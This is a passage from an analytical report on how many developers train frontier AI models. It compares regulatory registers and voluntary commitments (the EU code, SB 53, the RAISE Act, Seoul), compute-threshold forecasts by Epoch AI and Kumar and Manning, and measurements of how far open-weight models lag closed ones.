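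The page doesn't break down signatures by chapter, except in its note on xAI. A full breakdown still wouldn't identify the frontier developers, because the European Commission lets firms sign the safety chapter even if they have no model with systemic risk and no plans to build one. A signature is therefore a promise about conduct and doesn't show that the firm has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

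The list has also become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 names on 1 August 2025. A copy of the European Commission page from April 2026 still began with a company called Accexible, which was gone by September. That doesn't prove Accexible withdrew, because the Commission publishes signatures only with the signatory's agreement. (A much longer list, with over 180 organisations, belongs to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.)

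Meta is the clearest case of a company refusing to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes Meta as the most notable company to have declined as of January 2026, and says that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either. No Chinese frontier developer was on the Commission's September list. A company that doesn't sign must still follow the law and demonstrate compliance in some other way, but the public loses one of the few signs that the company accepts that the rules apply to it.

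### California's scattered frameworks and New York's coming register

A framework published under SB 53 should be stronger evidence than a signature on a voluntary code. A company that publishes one because the law requires it acknowledges that it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds.

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its own website, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law doesn't create a central list, and no official tally of these documents appears to be public. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the law took effect, but a full count would mean checking every plausible company's site and deciding which documents qualify. Several firms had safety policies long before California required them, so having one doesn't show that a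 firm has crossed 10^26 FLOP. A firm with no published framework might be below either threshold, or it might be breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act should produce a cleaner record. Its registration section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give the firm's identity, every name it trades under, its offices in the state and its major owners. A privately held firm must list anyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the previous five years. The firm must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the facts change materially. The state's new AI office must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

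These provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, but the portal requires a login. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) found that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of firms that must register, but does not report that they have. There is therefore no public record yet of who has registered.

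The first list could correct the outside estimates. If Google and Meta file alongside the three developers already known to be above 10^26 FLOP, the known total would rise to five even if no one had trained a new model. Chinese developers are less likely to appear. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated training compute is about a tenth of New York's threshold, so DeepSeek could lawfully offer the model there without appearing on the list. A start-up above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold would also be missing, because only large frontier developers have to register, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

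The list's completeness will also depend on enforcement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus whatever the firm owes towards the office's running costs. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the smallest revenue that triggers the duty. A firm like OpenAI probably cares more about its reputation and the ban on operating without a filing than about the money. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would act against firms that fail to register, according to The Paypers. The state's attorney general has since announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The register will be nearly the only part of the state's files that publicly names companies, because incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law and the annual summaries that begin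 in 2028 will be anonymous.

### The Seoul commitments and company safety policies

The broadest voluntary record dates from May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set out which risks it would consider intolerable.

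In the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, and METR did not count the other eight signatories. The figure predates SB 53 and the EU's code, so the number today is probably higher.

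Z.ai signed in Seoul as Zhipu, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company published no safety framework for its open-weight model GLM-5.2. The article also reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. The Seoul list would help a regulator identify Z.ai, but it contains no account of how the company manages this model's risks.

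### The records beside the two counts

The table below covers the 16 developers that appear in Epoch AI's census or were within 13 points of the leader on the ECI in May 2026. It also includes three companies that appear in all the voluntary records but in neither count. It has no columns for the EU's list of models, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because none has a public list of names.

| Developer | In the compute census (mid-2025) | Within 13 ECI points (May 2026) | EU code (September 2026) | Seoul commitments (May 2024 and later) | METR's count (March 2025) |
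|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Signed | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Signed | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Signed | Signed | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | Not listed | Joined later | Yes |
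| Inflection | Yes | No | Not listed | Signed | No |
| ByteDance | Yes | No | Not listed | No | No |
| Huawei | Yes | No | Not listed | No | No |
| Aramco | Yes | No | Not listed | No | No |
| MiniMax | No | Yes | Not listed | Joined later | No |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | Not listed | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Not listed | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | Yes | Not listed | No | No |
| Amazon | No | No | Signed | Signed | Yes |
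| Cohere | No | No | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | No | Signed | Signed | Yes |

Only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI appear in every column, counting xAI's partial signature of the EU code. Meta is missing only from the EU code column, because it refused to sign. The records support the few-developers premise fairly well if it means that a small group of firms has accepted public obligations for frontier models. They don't show that this group includes every developer with a comparable model. Six of the 16 developers in the two counts appear in none of the voluntary records, and five of those six are Chinese.

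The reasons for not signing the EU's code vary. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so Inflection had largely stopped competing at the frontier by the time the EU wrote the code. Aramco and Huawei may not offer their large models in the EU and so have nothing to sign for, though neither seems to have said so. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have models whose estimated compute is close to or below 10^25 FLOP, which could excuse them from the safety chapter. That doesn't explain why they haven't signed the transparency and copyright chapters, which cover duties that start at about 10^23 FLOP. Open-weight release doesn't explain it either, because, as Arab 48 points out, the copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory under an open licence.

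Some schemes leave developers out by design. The Next Web describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models. The framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, so a count of its participants would omit most of the Chinese developers in the table, however capable their models became.

The records also include companies that appear in neither count. Amazon, Cohere and Microsoft may have signed because they intended to build frontier models, because they sell access to other firms' models, or because signing takes little effort and pleases customers. Microsoft's signature is a reason to check whether the census is incomplete, but not evidence that the company had trained a model above the threshold.

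A developer that has never published a model or written to a regulator would be missing from all of these records. The AI Office can demand documents from a provider that stays silent, and New York can fine one, but only if they know it exists. To find such providers, regulators still depend on searches like Epoch AI's.

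## Forecasts of how many models will cross the thresholds

The counts and registers cover only models already trained, but a legal threshold stays in force for years. In the spring of 2025, two groups of researchers forecast how many models would cross the main compute thresholds in the following years. Both expected the number above any fixed threshold to rise steeply, far beyond "a handful". Neither group predicted how many developers would build those models. It is hard to tell whether either forecast is on track because so little is known about the compute used for recent closed models.

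### Dividing up the total training compute

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning project the total compute that all developers will use for training each year to 2028. They divide each year's total among models of different sizes, using Epoch AI's data on past models as a guide. To estimate the number of models in each size class, they divide the class's share of the compute by the training compute of a typical model in that class. They then add up the models in the classes above a threshold to get the forecast.

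Suppose that developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in a single year (these numbers are invented). One record-setting model uses 30% of it. Another 40% goes to four models of 10^27 FLOP each, 20% to ten models of 2 × 10^26, and the last 10% to fifty models of 2 × 10^25. That makes 15 models above 10^26 FLOP and 65 above 10^25. The fifty smallest use only a tenth of the compute but are more than three quarters of the models above 10^25, so a forecast of how many models will cross that threshold depends heavily on how developers divide a small part of the total compute.

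Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the American and Korean threshold, their median is 81, with an interval from 45 to 148. About half of the models above the European threshold would then also exceed the American and Korean one, compared with about one in nine now, according to published estimates.

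They also forecast how many models a frontier-relative threshold would cover. If the threshold is one tenth of the largest training run to date, the median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. The 165 figure is a running total, so it isn't directly comparable with these annual figures, but the annual number of models above a fixed threshold also rises.

### Why a fixed threshold covers more models every year

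Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fixed threshold equal to a tenth of the largest run's compute would equal a hundredth of the largest run's about 17 months later. The EU's threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute when that model came out in March 2023, and by July 2025 it was a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

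The table below shows how this affects the count in an invented example. Developers release 40 models every year. Four use between 1/5 and all of the compute of that year's largest run, eight use between 1/25 and 1/5, twelve between 1/125 and 1/25, and sixteen between 1/625 and 1/125. The fixed threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the frontier-relative threshold is 1/5 of the largest run's compute.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Fixed threshold as a share of the largest run | New models above the fixed threshold | Running total | New models above the relative threshold |
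|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 1/5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1/25 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1/125 | 24 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 1/625 | 40 | 80 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 1/3,125 | 40 | 120 | 4 |

In this example, no developer releases more models than before and no new firm enters. The running total still grows thirtyfold in four years, because ordinary models grow along with the record-setting ones and pass a fixed threshold. Growth slows once every new model is above the threshold, since the total can then rise only by the number of models released each year. Kumar and Manning forecast the same general shape, with counts that grow faster than a straight line but more slowly than an exponential.

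The relative count stays at four because the example assumes that the number of models near the top stays constant. That assumption about competition could be wrong. If twenty firms could afford training runs close to the largest, a frontier-relative threshold would also cover many more models.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from spending on the computing cluster, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then takes the historical distribution of other models' sizes relative to the largest, and adjusts it for the number of models expected within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, it projects how many models will appear each year, draws that many from the adjusted distribution, and counts those above each threshold. An interactive tool lets readers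 explore the results.

The three scenarios differ in spending, in the total number of models and in how many of them are near the top.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
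| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The aggressive column seems less plausible than the other two because training all of its models would need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while the projections Epoch AI consulted centre on about 100 gigawatts for all AI use worldwide. A similar check led the researchers to lower the spending in their median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

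Epoch AI's median projection reaches about 80 models above 10^26 by 2028, while Kumar and Manning's reaches 81 at the end of that year. If Epoch AI means the start of 2028, as it does for 2027 and 2030, its projection is about a year ahead of theirs. The two forecasts agree on the direction, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because both rely on the same database of past models.

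What the projection counts also depends on that database's criteria. Epoch AI includes a model if it is "notable", meaning it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, cost a lot to train, was widely used or was historically important. The model must also be public, and the researchers must be able to estimate its training compute. Further training of an existing model doesn't add to the count, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, count as one model.

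These rules matter little near the frontier, where almost every model is notable, but they matter much more far below it. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. The projection could therefore be too low by a factor of four for thresholds far below the frontier. If current growth continues, 10^26 FLOP will be far below the frontier by about 2030, so the figure of 235 may be an undercount even if every assumption holds.

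The researchers also tested their method on past data. When they extrapolated from data up to 2022, their forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five models across four high thresholds. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. The test is fairly reassuring if the trend stays steady, but less informative about a period in which developers stop publishing the data.

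### What is known by late 2026

As of early December 2026, published estimates put only four models above 10^26 FLOP, all from the first seven months of 2025. The median projection for the start of 2027 is about 30, and even the conservative one is about ten.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025, so it would be wrong to conclude that the forecast has failed. The forecast assumed that data would become more complete. It extrapolated that the share of notable models with a compute estimate would rise from about 70% in 2025 (61 of 88) to about 90% by 2030 (140 of 155).

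Hardware doesn't rule out the higher figures. Under the European Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic about 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI about 600,000. Any of the five could have trained several models with that much compute each during 2026 while still using most of its chips for other work.

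For the median projection to be right, about 26 models must have crossed the threshold without a published estimate. The five companies have released enough models since the summer of 2025 to make that conceivable. But many have names like GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and may be the same base model with further training, which Epoch AI would count once. The conservative figure requires only six more models, so it looks much easier to reach.

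The frontier-relative threshold, one tenth of the largest known training run, was about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP after xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, and Grok 4 raised it slightly in July. Six models from 2025 have compute estimates above the threshold that applied when they came out: the four above 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI's census lists five more models from that year without compute figures, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and it stops in the middle of the year. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 models is therefore quite possible but can't be confirmed. This check also assumes that Grok 4's run was the largest. If a closed developer has secretly trained a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold would be ten times higher.

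The forecast for models trained with over 10^25 FLOP looks safer. If developers kept up their 2024 pace of about two such models a month, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028. That is within Kumar and Manning's 90% interval but well below their median, which would require the pace to increase by more than half.

### If the largest runs stop growing so fast

The largest known training run has barely grown since Grok-3 in February 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by now. The median projection puts the first models above 10^27 FLOP in 2026, a year after the first above 10^26, but none is publicly known.

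Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. The company needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. Josh You didn't expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

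Limits on the length of training runs and the speed of data centre construction also suggest that training compute will grow more slowly. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, developers will reach that length around 2027. Building a very large data centre typically takes one to three years. The largest one known has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and the next largest step, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is growth of a little over twofold a year. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but this is less efficient.

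Leading developers also can't increase their computing power faster than the world's total indefinitely. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total about tripled. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep outgrowing the total at that rate. Their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

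The number of models above a fixed threshold would keep rising even if the largest training runs grew more slowly. If the largest run in the worked example stopped growing in year 2, developers would still add twelve models above the threshold every year. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending levels off at clusters of about $30 billion, and the number of models above 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61 by 2030. The forecast that a fixed threshold will cover far more models than it does today is therefore much more reliable than any particular total.

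### Compute outside the main training run

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, is harder to fit into the forecasts. Developers use it to turn a pre-trained model into a "reasoning" model. At first it brought large gains for a tiny fraction of the cost of pre-training, which is one reason companies put off bigger pre-training runs. Transformer reported that by late 2025 the cost of reinforcement learning was becoming comparable to that of pre-training.

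Growth in reinforcement learning compute could make Epoch AI's projection too low as an estimate of how many models will cross the legal thresholds. If a company spends 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning with an old base model, the projected count does not increase, although EU law would count that compute.

Computing power can also grow without producing many more large models. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI analysis found that final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that still held for OpenAI in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of its total compute, and the rest went to experiments and serving users. Kumar and Manning's method starts from total training compute, so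 it is sensitive to this split. If developers shift chips from training to serving users, there is less compute to divide among new models.

The last uncertainty is how many independent developers will remain. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to its competitors. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has rented all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. When a developer merges, stops building frontier models or rents out its computing capacity, the chips stay in use, so the number of large models may hardly change even if the number of independent developers falls.

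### From models to developers

Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning give figures only for models, and Epoch AI leaves a forecast of the number of developers to future work. Dividing a model forecast by the census's ratio of 2.75 models per developer would overstate the number of developers, because the ratio will rise as existing developers release more models. At the current ratio, 165 models would mean 60 developers.

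The yearly rate is a better guide to the number of developers. Going from 33 models in mid-2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 takes about 38 new models a year. That requires 19 developers if each releases two large models a year, or nine to ten developers if each releases four. The median forecast is therefore compatible with fewer developers than the 12 in the census, or with over 50% more.

There is some reason to expect the higher end of that range at 10^25 FLOP. As the threshold falls further behind the frontier, more of the new models that cross it come from firms with smaller budgets, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are already close to it. Other developers also have access to compute, since the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

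The number of developers near the frontier is probably smaller. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each release three of these, five to seven are left for everyone else, so the group could include at most ten developers. The premise that there are few developers could therefore remain true of the firms with the largest training runs while it becomes false of those above 10^25 FLOP.

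## Measuring the lag with public benchmark indexes

Regulators have less reason to worry about an extra developer near the frontier if it took years to get there. On public benchmarks, followers catch up in months. Most estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models two to six months behind the best closed ones, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the lag.

### Months and points

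The speed of the frontier links the lag, in months, to the score gap, in points:

score gap ≈ lag × points the frontier gains per month.

If the frontier speeds up, the score gap can therefore grow while the lag shrinks. This happened in early 2026, according to the scores in Epoch AI's May table. On 27 January, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 on the ECI, 6.0 points below the record of 154.2. The frontier had first passed 148.2 with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the lag was 5.7 months. By 23 April, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and OpenAI had just raised the record to 159.4. The gap had grown to 7.8 points, but the frontier had passed 151.6 only 5.1 months earlier, so the lag had shrunk.

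The gap in index points shows how much weaker the follower is. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes in half of attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If that relation still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

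### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI's most recent general study of the lag, dated 29 May 2026, covers the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, the researchers take the open-weight model with the highest score so far and find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that model. The lag for each day is the time since that earlier date, and the headline figure is the average over all the days.

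ECI scores are estimates, so the researchers need a rule for ties. They use bootstrap samples, which are new sets of benchmark results drawn at random from the real set with replacement, so some results appear several times and others drop out. Refitting the index to each sample gives every model a slightly different score, and the spread shows how much a score depends on which results were drawn. The researchers compare two models within the same sample, because a sample that raises one model's score often raises the other's too.

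An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier record holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, since a model can score lower in 19 out of 20 samples and still count as caught up. Like a significance test, it treats two models as equal until the data show a difference. Noisier data tend to shorten the measured lag, because a model with few test results has scores that vary widely across samples, which makes it easier to reach the 5% threshold against a stronger model.

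Under the 5% rule, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. If the open-weight model's own score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average would be six months. Both averages cover the same models over the same days, so anyone quoting one should say which rule it uses. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

### Kimi K2.6 as a worked case

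Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The record had been about 150 from GPT-5's release until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore beat the record that had stood until 153 days before its release, which puts its lag at about five months.

But Gemini 3 Pro was only 1.9 points ahead, which may count as a tie under the 5% rule. If so, the lag runs from the next record, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro set in December. If that also counts as a tie, the lag runs from February. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which leads would count as ties in Epoch AI's samples. Measuring how long open-weight models took to match GPT-5 itself gives a much longer lag.

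| What counts as the lag | Start date | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's score | 18 November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.0 months |
| The same, with Gemini 3 Pro treated as a tie | 11 December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.3 months |
| The same, with GPT-5.2 Pro also treated as a tie | 5 February 2026 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 2.4 months |
| Time for an open-weight model to score above GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 8.4 months |

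The difference between 5.0 and 8.4 months comes from the timing of open-weight releases, not statistical noise. Between releases, the lag grows by one day every day. On 19 April no open-weight model in the table scored higher than GPT-5, so the strict lag was 8.4 months. The next day Kimi K2.6 scored more than a point higher than GPT-5, and the lag dropped to 5.0 months. By 28 May it had risen to 6.3 months.

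The lag grows between strong open-weight releases and drops at each one. Measuring it only on the days of those releases gives the low points. Measuring how long open-weight models took to match a particular closed model gives something closer to the peaks, and averaging over all days gives a value in between. Most public estimates differ in which of these they measure.

The time to match a closed model is the most relevant figure for a government worried about one that has just come out. The release-day lag measures how up to date the newest open-weight model is, and that figure is more alarming.

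### From a year to three months to four

Epoch AI's estimates of the lag have fallen since 2024, partly because its methods changed. TIME reported that in Epoch's 2024 study, the best open models trailed by about a year. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

Epoch AI then estimated that the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was about three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). This period includes the months the 2024 study was based on, so the shorter average can't simply mean that followers became faster after 2024.

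The October study drew one line for the closed frontier and another for the open-weight frontier, measured the time lag between them at each score, and averaged the results. Every point on the scale therefore counted equally, however long the frontier stayed there. GPT-4's lead lasted more than a year but covered only a few points on the ECI, so it affects this average less than it would a day-by-day average. The study also counted ties as catching up, so it treated DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, as having caught up after about 14 months.

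Estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B was behind range from zero to 16 months, depending on the definition and the index. The model took 16 months to match GPT-4. In the October 2025 study it was level with the frontier, because its score of 128 was not significantly below the 130 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another index and puts it 71 days behind at release.

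Epoch AI points out that the four-month estimate for early 2026 is slightly higher than the previous one. This is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the two studies average differently. The large drop from a year is partly real, since no open-weight release since 2024 has taken close to 16 months to match a leading closed model on these indexes.

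### Open against closed, and Chinese against American

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each day, the researchers calculated how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. At the end of the period, none had passed OpenAI's o3 from April 2025.

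The seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is twice the 3.5-month gap between open and closed models over nearly the same period, although Epoch AI says the two gaps closely resemble each other. Some resemblance is expected, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. Much of the difference probably comes from method. The country study averages the gap over days, so GPT-4's long lead counts in full, and its one-point margin produces fewer ties than the open-closed study's significance test.

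The rest comes from models that are on different sides in the two comparisons. Llama 3.1 405B is American and open-weight, so in the summer of 2024 it closed the gap between open and closed models without narrowing the gap between China and the US. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service, so the model counts as Chinese but not open. By December 2026, American open-weight models were further behind than Chinese ones. Raschka found that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

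The open-closed lag measures how long a capability is available only through a service that its developer can monitor or switch off, so it is more relevant to misuse by individuals. The US-China lag is the better figure for judging export controls because it measures how long only firms under American law have the capability.

Neither comparison includes closed American followers, though such firms are central to the premise that few developers reach the frontier. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scored 155.1. By the scores in Epoch AI's May table, the frontier first passed that level on 5 February, so Meta was about two months behind. Rich firms that most studies of followers leave out may therefore have the shortest lags.

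### Calculations from Artificial Analysis' indexes

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that outsiders have used for their own estimates. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version as an equally weighted average of results in knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the company showed open-weight models trailing by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023.

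*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies version 4.1 of the index to 324 open-weight models. For each of the 23 that beat every earlier open-weight model, it gives the time since a closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model in June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. The smallest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the largest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. These lags are measured on release day, so they are low points, and the lag grows until a better open-weight model comes out.

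The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. In the October 2025 ECI table, DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than any closed model released before OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, which would make its release-day lag about 3.5 months. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index uses tests that are hard for today's models, and weaker models from 2023 bunch together near the bottom, where their order is unreliable. The order of 2024 models may also be somewhat unreliable. The two indexes agree much better on recent models.

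Score gaps from the same winter give a third result. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculated closed models' average lead across leading benchmarks. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that this lead fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 that August and almost nothing in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 by the summer of 2026. Mozilla's gap was therefore close to zero in a period when another calculation shows the widest lag on record. Results on a single test can differ from both. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 scored 20 points higher than the best downloadable model of the time.

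In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) showed how misleading a trend on one index can be. The lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection. When he repeated the calculation for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes, the average lag was flat at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most other measures had grown moderately.

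Raschka published his measurements on 3 December. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. The Progress Index is an item response theory estimate, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, so it belongs to the same statistical family as the ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. The 64-day lag at release was the shortest of any flagship release he lists.

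### A new lag with each training method

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues against plotting one continuous trend. In its account, a leading lab finds a new way to train models and jumps ahead. Other labs then work out what it did, partly through distillation, and close the gap until the next method opens a new one.

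Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. The first era was about scaling up. In mid-2023, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on their composite, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models took until July 2024 to close that gap. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1 started only 12 points behind, and an updated R1 caught up in May 2025, after 8.5 months. The third era is about agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. They start it in November 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months.

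They conclude that each new generation of open-weight models takes half as long to catch up. The evidence for a steady halving is thin because it covers only three eras and the result depends on which model the lag is measured from. On their own benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of about 29% rather than half.

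The idea that the lag moves in cycles is more convincing than the rate. It helps explain why the lag was near zero in the summer of 2024 and longer a few months later, and why a three-year average is a poor forecast for any one month. It also suggests that governments have the most time before followers catch up just after a lab introduces a new training method, when they know least about what the new models can do.

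GLM-5.2 shows how release-day lags differ from catch-up times. It was 3.4 months behind in the calculation from the Intelligence Index, but Cloutier and colleagues count it as catching up with GPT-5.2 after six months. Both figures can be right, because GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2, which was released in December, and came close to a model from March.

### Estimates since May 2026

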